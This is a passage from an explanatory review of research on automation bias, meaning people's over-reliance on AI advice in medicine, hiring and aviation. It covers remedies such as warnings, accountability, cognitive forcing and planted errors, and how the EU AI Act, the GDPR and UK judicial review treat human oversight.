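Time pressure did not make negative consultations more common, but it increased the influence of the AI's number. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure also made automation bias more severe, because the experts' estimates in negative consultations were further from the truth. That conclusion is uncertain because the errors varied so widely that a gap of eight points between two sets of 19 cases could easily be chance. Overall, the AI made the experts more accurate, both with and without the time limit.

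In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, more experienced experts relied on the AI less. The study sorted 28 participants into four groups, from under five years of experience to over 15, and each step up was associated with a drop of 0.06 in reliance on a scale from 0 to 1. The least and most experienced groups therefore differed by about 0.18, compared with an average reliance of 0.51. Only two participants had under five years of experience, while 15 had more than 15 years.

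But the reliance score also rises when an expert's judgment varies between the two sessions. If experience makes pathologists more consistent, their scores would fall even if they relied on the AI just as much. The analysis also did not test whether experienced pathologists had fewer negative consultations, so it is evidence that they relied on the AI less but not that they were better at rejecting its mistakes.

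Rosbach and colleagues cite a similar result from Dreiseitl and Binder (2005), who found that less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a decision aid disagreed with them.

### Prescribing alerts and chatbot advice

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested 120 medical students in their last two years of study, who had learned about safe prescribing but not yet worked as doctors. Each student prescribed drugs for nine imaginary patients, three without alerts, three with correct alerts and three with incorrect ones. Every patient's list included one drug that was clearly dangerous for that patient. The incorrect alerts warned about a safe drug instead of the dangerous one.

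Compared with having no alerts, the students made 58.8 percent fewer prescribing errors when the alerts were correct and 86.6 percent more when they were incorrect. These totals include mistakes unrelated to the alerts, such as copying errors, so the effect is clearer in the two kinds of error that the alerts could influence.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students prescribed the dangerous drug | 49.1% of cases | 8.3% | 77.8% |
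| Students left out a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students could have caught both kinds of error by opening a drug reference built into the system. The researchers had told them to check every alert against it and to believe the reference if the two disagreed, so accepting a false alert was hard to justify. But the researchers had also told them the alerts were "highly accurate", when they were wrong for half of the patients with alerts. The students missed about half of the dangerous prescriptions even without alerts, which suggests that many lacked the knowledge or the habit of checking. The experiment shows how people with some training and little experience behave, but it included no practicing doctors for comparison. The paper does cite a study of general practitioners by Goddard and colleagues, in which wrong advice led some doctors to abandon correct prescribing decisions.

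In a 2025 randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate the models' answers critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the model's real recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted the model.

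Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those whose recommendations included errors. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases, and the second group's in 76.1 percent. That gap of about 14 points is an average over all six cases, but only three had added errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about 29 points, so the effect of the wrong recommendations was probably much larger than the six-case average.

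The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell how many of these diagnoses the physicians would have got wrong anyway. We also can't tell whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. Sánchez makes the same point, and describes another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. Some of what looks like automation bias among physicians may therefore be ordinary deference to an adviser.

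Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with access and 74 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Goh and colleagues did not record why access helped so little. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

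Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that distrust of algorithms is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. If so, experts may make fewer commission errors partly because they discount all advice. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but were no more willing to accept right advice.

### Officials and recruiters

Research on officials and recruiters has examined whether people defer to a machine in general or only when it confirms what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call the second pattern "selective adherence". *Michael is better than Mehmet* reports that their experiment found selective adherence when an algorithm negatively assessed someone from a stereotyped ethnic minority.

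Alon-Barkat and Busuioc later repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, who showed neither general automation bias nor selective adherence. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. Officials may have learned from it about a failure that most would never have noticed in their own cases, which would make it a kind of outcome feedback for the whole profession. But there was no similar test of civil servants before the scandal, so its effect remains a guess.

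*Michael is better than Mehmet* examined both patterns in hiring. In an online experiment, 260 people chose applicants for two jobs using scores that seemed to come from an algorithm. Participants could change the scores, and for some, the scores were biased against certain applicants.

When the researchers asked directly, about 60 percent of the participants who saw biased scores said they had not noticed the bias. Yet participants who saw biased scores changed more of them than those who saw unbiased scores. They could apparently see that individual scores were wrong without realizing that the errors had a pattern. People who changed more scores were more likely to notice the bias, which fits the view that people stop checking. Those with more negative attitudes toward the applicants were less likely to notice it, which fits selective adherence better.

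Experience might help a recruiter recognize a good application despite a low score, or it might reinforce the same preferences that the algorithm learned from past hiring decisions. The experiment cannot show which effect is stronger because it compared biased scores with unbiased ones and did not compare experienced recruiters with beginners.

### Professionals using AI at work

The laboratory experiments include many more wrong recommendations than most working systems would produce. Sánchez reviews one important trial in actual practice that had more encouraging results. The trial, MASAI, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women in Sweden to breast screening with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each image. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard procedure. It caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with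 73.8 percent, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women.

So radiologists can work with an accurate system without automation bias canceling out its benefits. The trial did not measure how often the system's mistakes misled them. It also did not compare experienced readers with inexperienced ones, because it was a comparison of two ways of organizing screening.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) looked for signs that physicians in ordinary practice were copying a chatbot's assessments. It compared clinical notes written by physicians who had the chatbot's help with notes written by physicians who did not. A computer could tell the two sets of notes apart only slightly better than chance, and the two groups did not differ significantly in their diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

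The paper treats this as compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's output. The comparison does make wholesale copying unlikely. But if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as the physicians, they could have followed it often without changing their notes much. The comparison also does not separate out the cases in which the chatbot was wrong, which would reveal automation bias.

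Working with AI may also weaken the expertise that protects people. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before their centers introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterward. The drop could mean that they had come to depend on the AI's prompts, but it could also reflect differences between the patients in the two periods, because the study did not assign anyone at random.

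Experience with a system does not necessarily reveal how good it is, either. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who examined 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time and could not judge the model's performance across all patients. However, these figures don't measure how often clinicians followed the alerts, and those who were tired of false alarms may have ignored them.

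### Which mistakes professionals get to see

People in most of these jobs do get some outcome feedback, but usually about only one kind of mistake.

| Profession | Mistakes that usually come to light | Mistakes that often stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots | Acting on a false warning, once mechanics inspect the aircraft | Failing to cross-check when the computer happens to be right |
| Breast radiologists | Calling back a healthy woman, after further tests | Missing a cancer, until it causes symptoms or appears at a later screening |
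| Pathologists estimating tumor cells | Few, unless someone recounts the cells | Most wrong estimates |
| Prescribing doctors | Giving a drug that causes an obvious reaction | Leaving out a useful drug because of a false alert |
| Diagnosing doctors | A wrong diagnosis, if the patient gets worse under their care | A wrong diagnosis in a patient who recovers anyway or goes elsewhere |
| Recruiters | Hiring someone who does badly | Rejecting someone who would have done well |
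| Benefits officials | Refusing a valid claim, if the person appeals | Approving an invalid claim |

If people learn from experience mainly about the mistakes they see, experience should protect radiologists better against false alarms than against missed cancers. The results so far are consistent with this. The very experienced readers in the aneurysm study ignored the AI's false marks, while the NHS readers missed many more cancers when the AI marked nothing. But these results would also fit the view that people stop checking, because only a mark gives an expert something specific to inspect.

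Each radiologist also has few missed cancers to learn from. In the AI group of the Swedish trial, about 1.55 women per 1,000 had a cancer diagnosed between screenings. At that rate, a radiologist who read 5,000 screenings a year would have about eight such cases, and some of those cancers would not have been visible on the original image. Even a radiologist who heard about all eight would learn very slowly whether the AI's failure to flag a cancer had contributed to the miss.

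The pathology results, in which more experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, are harder to explain by feedback. Rosbach and colleagues note that counting cells exactly is too slow for routine work, so pathologists seldom learn the true percentage of tumor cells. A DNA test may not reveal a mistake either. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage in a sample that has too few tumor cells for the test, the test may miss a mutation and appear to show that the patient does not have it. The more experienced pathologists may have gained skill from training and colleagues, or only more confidence in their own judgment, but the experiment did not test which.

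None of these experiments varied experience and feedback separately. A screening program could do so by giving some radiologists, chosen at random from those with similar years of practice, regular reports on the women they had cleared who later turned out to have cancer. If feedback makes experience useful, those radiologists should get better at finding the cancers that the AI misses.

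## Which remedies work, and what the law asks for

Regular reports on missed cancers are one possible remedy for automation bias. Cheaper ones include warning people about the bias, holding them accountable and adding a second person. Trials of these remedies also test explanations of the bias. If it occurs because people stop checking, anything that gets them to look again should help. If people cannot learn how good the aid is, urging them to be careful will do little, and they need information about its errors. If most reliance is reasonable, remedies that reduce it will make people reject right advice as well as wrong advice.

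A fair trial therefore has to count both the wrong advice people stop following and the right advice they start rejecting. Suppose a person and an aid disagree on 100 cases, and the aid is right on 70 of them. A remedy stops the person from following wrong advice in six cases but makes them reject right advice in ten. Automation bias has fallen, but the person now gets four more cases wrong.

### Warnings, reminders and a second person

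The flight experiment with 144 students tested several remedies at once. The researchers added a co-pilot to half of the crews. They told some students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told others that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

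| What students learned | False instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could verify instructions | 3.84 (64%) |
| They must verify instructions | 3.31 (55%) |
| They must verify, and why people make these errors | 2.59 (43%) |

In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The co-pilot and the "Verify" prompt had no significant effect on either type of error.

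When the aid gives an instruction, people have something specific to check, but to catch an event that the aid misses, they have to watch every gauge. The "Verify" prompt may have failed because it appeared with both right and wrong instructions, so it did not help people tell which ones to check.

It is less clear that the lesson about bias caused the improvement. Skitka reports that students who received it did better than those who were only told to verify. But the gap of 0.7 errors could be chance, because each group had only about 32 crews and scores varied widely within groups. Some of the improvement may have come from being told to verify.

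Skitka also does not say whether the training made students ignore correct prompts. The earlier flight experiment had 88 correct prompts and six false ones. With that mix, a student who followed 1.25 fewer false prompts but missed two more correct ones would make more errors overall.

The result for co-pilots is a problem for the "four-eyes principle", a popular safeguard in which a second person reviews or repeats an important decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends it. On average, crews in the flight experiment missed 31 percent of the events that the aid failed to announce. If two people each missed 31 percent independently, both would miss about 10 percent. The pairs did not come close to that improvement, probably because the co-pilot was busy with multiplication problems and both people relied on the same aid.

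The EDPS also describes a stricter version, in which two people assess a case without knowing each other's decision. That removes one source of shared mistakes, but both people can still follow the same wrong advice unless at least one of them decides without seeing it.

### Holding people accountable

Research on accountability has had mixed results. *Check the box!* cites another experiment by Skitka's group, in which people made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But in *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots may already feel so accountable that an experimenter can add little.

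*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students on a simulated task of telling friends from enemies. The students had an aid that was right 80 percent of the time for some and 60 percent for others. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but only if they were not accountable for their performance. This fits the view that people stop checking, since a bad aid causes fewer errors for someone who checks carefully.

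*Check the box!* tested both a warning and an appeal to responsibility. Its 93 participants, nearly all students, acted as recruiters. In each of two tasks, they chose five of ten applicants with help from a dashboard that scored each applicant. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose degree it had failed to recognize.

One group read that similar systems made errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. Another read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterward. A control group read neither message.

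The appeal to responsibility made people feel more responsible, but they checked no more than the control group did. The warned group did check more, opening an average of 15 pages of detailed information about the applicants in the first task, compared with eight in the control group. They also rated their own decisions more highly, but they did not choose significantly better applicants in either task. Out of five choices, they averaged 4.39 correct in both tasks, while the control group averaged 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second.

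In the second task, the warned group spent significantly more time on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, but the planted errors were visible only on the pages about the applicants' backgrounds. The task was also so easy that it left little room for improvement. Still, the experiment suggests that a warning can make people check more without helping them find the errors.

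What people are held accountable for also matters. *Check the box!* cites research in which people did better when they were accountable for how they made a decision, but not when accountable for its result. A badly chosen target can make checking worse. EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing debt notices, but their targets rewarded the number they issued, and many sent out notices without a proper review.

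Holding people accountable for outcomes also works badly when only some outcomes are visible. A loan officer who has to answer for every default has a reason to refuse more applicants.

### Making people think first

Another approach, called "cognitive forcing", changes the screen so that people have to think before they can accept the advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

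Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing with AI advice in 2021. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), withholding information or making people commit to an answer before seeing the advice reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But people often found the most effective versions the most frustrating or cumbersome. This is a serious drawback at work, where people may look for ways around a safeguard they dislike.

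Later results have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people who judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. If people follow wrong advice because they avoid mental effort, these are the people who most need the remedy. Requiring them to wait or type an answer does not ensure that they think hard about the case.

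Deciding first does not prevent negative consultations either. The pathologists had made their own estimates before they saw the machine's, and still abandoned some that were right. Having their own estimates let them compare the two answers but did not help them tell which was right.

Deciding first also takes extra time. If a clerk had to read the amount on every invoice before seeing the software's answer, the software would save the clerk little work.

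### Explanations that make checking easier

People often accept wrong advice more readily when it comes with an explanation, even though the explanation could help them spot bad reasons. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

Suppose a computer reports an irregular heartbeat. If it highlights the beats behind the diagnosis, a doctor can check them and perhaps reject the diagnosis in seconds. If it instead prints a paragraph about the usual signs of an irregular heartbeat, the doctor still has to read the whole tracing.

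An easily understood explanation can still be hard to check. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Their choices were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) interprets the five studies in terms of the effort and benefits of checking, and says that explanations help when they make checking easier or more worthwhile. This fits the view that people save effort and the view that reliance is reasonable equally well. In the checking formula from the invoice example, a good explanation makes a check easier or more likely to find an error, so people who then check more are responding sensibly.

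These results also complicate the case for cognitive forcing. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which people saw either part or all of an AI system's solution. Partial solutions made people less likely to rely on wrong answers than no explanation did, but complete solutions reduced that reliance further. Holding back information may make people think, but it can also withhold what they need to find the mistake.

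### Creating the missing feedback

People don't learn from any of these remedies how often the aid is wrong. An organization can find out by planting cases with known answers and following up a sample of decisions, then report the results to the people who made those decisions.

Airport security already uses planted cases. EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts realistic images of weapons or other threats into the X-rays that screeners examine. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught each one. EDPS recommends the method for people who oversee automated decisions, but gives no figures for how much it improves their work. *Check the box!* also suggests planting errors in hiring software and pointing out the ones people miss, but its experiment did not test this.

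The closest evidence in the automation bias literature comes from the life-support simulation, where failure training helped students only with the kind of error they had practiced on. Planted cases should therefore include both missed problems and false alarms. If a hospital planted only false marks on scans, radiologists would get no practice at finding cancers that the AI had not marked.

Planted errors can also make an aid seem less accurate than it is. If an aid is wrong 1 percent of the time and the organization plants errors in another 2 percent of cases, users will see about three times as many errors as the aid makes. Unless they learn which ones were planted, they may come to rely on the aid too little, as people did after the debugging exercise with hotel reviews. Planted errors also give only a rough measure of how well people catch mistakes. Someone who catches 14 of 20 might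 have a true catch rate anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent.

The third view also suggests that planting errors makes sense only where the real errors are worth catching. If the clerk's employer planted errors among the invoices and recorded which ones the clerk missed, the clerk would have a good personal reason to check every amount, but the employer would still be spending $10,000 on checks to save $2,700.

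Following up ordinary decisions gives a better picture of the aid. EDPS discusses sampling, or reviewing a subset of a system's decisions, mainly as a way to monitor the system when there are too many cases to review them all. It recommends reviewing more of the cases that are risky or in which the system has low confidence, and using the findings in training. It also warns that a sample can miss errors, and that reviewers may find an error only after it has caused harm.

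Checking more of the doubtful cases is sensible, but it distorts the measured error rate. Suppose an aid recommends refusing 1,000 applicants. It is unsure about 100 of them, 30 of whom deserve approval, and sure about the other 900, 45 of whom deserve approval. The true error rate is 75 in 1,000, or 7.5 percent. A reviewer who examines 50 cases from each group will find about 17 or 18 mistakes in 100 cases, more than twice the true rate. The organization should weight the results from each group by the group's real size before it tells staff how accurate the aid is.

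An organization can check some decisions with only a second review, such as having a radiologist who has not seen the AI's marks reread a sample of scans. To check refusals in lending and hiring, it may have to accept some people it would otherwise have refused.

Reports to individual users have the most direct support from experiments, those with Jones's students. The students got an answer within moments, but a radiologist might wait a year or two. Pooling the reports would make up for how few cases each person sees. With about eight missed cancers each per year, 50 radiologists would together have up to 400 cases a year, enough to show whether the AI often misses a particular kind of tumor.

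### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets special rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable those people to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely on the system automatically or too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

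Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, and to AI built into certain regulated products from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. The provider controls the screen and the instructions. The deployer, the Act's term for the organization that uses the system, controls workload, training and accountability, and its staff are the people who show the bias. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could reasonably read the two articles together and hold deployers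 responsible too.

Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will try to make users aware of automation bias just by adding a notice. The trials support this concern, because a lesson about automation bias did not reduce omission errors in the flight experiment, and a warning did not improve people's choices in *Check the box!* Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice should not be enough, since Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They propose that the Act's technical standards refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements can change with the evidence.

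The Act does not mention any other cognitive bias, such as algorithm aversion. A provider could therefore try to comply by encouraging people to doubt the system, even when it is usually right. The deployer and the people affected by its decisions would suffer the consequences. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to letting machines take over decisions. That is a defensible choice about who should be in charge, but it may mean accepting more wrong decisions.

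Article 14 also does not apply to every system on the high-risk list. A provider can exempt a system by deciding that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only supports an assessment that a person has already made. But the person may change that assessment because of the system's output, so the exemption covers some situations in which automation bias is likely.

Enforcement would be difficult even where the Act clearly applies. One wrong decision rarely proves bias, and rerunning the decisions as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the overseers' training or use time stamps to see whether they approved cases too quickly to have read them.

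Often nobody can say what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system that selects four of ten men and three of ten women. The provider's fairness test requires the rate for women to be at least 80 percent of the rate for men, so the system fails at 75 percent. An overseer might still judge the selection fair, and a court would apply discrimination law rather than the provider's threshold. With so few applicants, choosing one more woman would have made the rates equal.

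### When a human decision counts as automated

With some exceptions, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits important decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing. Having an employee approve each decision may not be enough to comply. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender's final decision depends decisively on it.

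Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organization could meet the AI Act's requirements on awareness and still break Article 22. Article 22 is hard to reconcile with the view that relying on AI is often reasonable. A loan officer who always follows a more accurate scoring system may be making the best possible decisions, but this habit could help show that the system is actually making them.

The EDPS paper gives practical advice and does not interpret the law. It suggests that organizations treat a system as automated if staff rely on it heavily, even if a person formally makes the decision. It also recommends outside audits of how staff use a system's advice. One audit found that Spanish police followed an algorithm's assessment of domestic violence risk in 95 percent of cases. The EDPS acknowledges that this could reflect trust in the tool. A raw agreement rate like this one is not enough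 to tell whether the police relied on the algorithm too much.

EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a way to intervene, relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit their role. The last condition can fail even when the others hold. In one study, 1,400 hiring and lending professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

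### Judicial review in the United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, people can challenge government decisions through judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, argue that existing law could cover automation bias, although courts had not yet applied it that way.

They identify several possible grounds. An official who looks only at a risk score may have ignored other relevant facts, or used the score for a decision it was not designed to support. One who follows every recommendation without thinking may have given up discretion that the law requires them to exercise. An official who relies on the computer instead of finding out the necessary facts may have failed in the duty to make proper inquiries.

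Some of these cases would not require proof of automation bias. If a benefits official overlooked a medical report, the claimant can point to that report without showing that a computer caused the oversight. Other cases would depend on a pattern, such as officials refusing everyone whom a system flagged as high risk. A claimant would then need detailed records of how often officials departed from the system's advice, and Kazim and Tomlinson warn that the government may not collect or publish them. Even good records would not show whether officials should have followed the system less.

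### Whether overseers have to learn the outcomes

None of the legal rules described here explicitly requires an organization to tell overseers how their decisions turned out. Article 14 of the AI Act requires awareness of automation bias. The Act also makes providers document how accurate they expect a system to be. In Lu and Yin's experiment, a single accuracy figure was enough to change how much people relied on a model. But a provider's figure may not hold for a deployer's cases, and overseers can't learn from it which of their own decisions were wrong.

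Article 22 of the GDPR concerns how much influence a person has over a decision, not whether the person learns from it. The duty of inquiry in British law concerns the facts officials should find out before they decide. The EDPS comes closest to addressing learning. It recommends, but does not require, showing overseers examples of failures, giving them feedback on planted cases and using audit findings in training.

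Laux and Ruschemeier's proposal could indirectly make outcome feedback part of the law. If standards for the AI Act had to reflect current research, a provider or deployer might have to explain why its overseers never learn the results of their decisions. A hospital could often give its overseers those results. An employer would have more trouble, because it doesn't know how the applicants it rejected would have performed.
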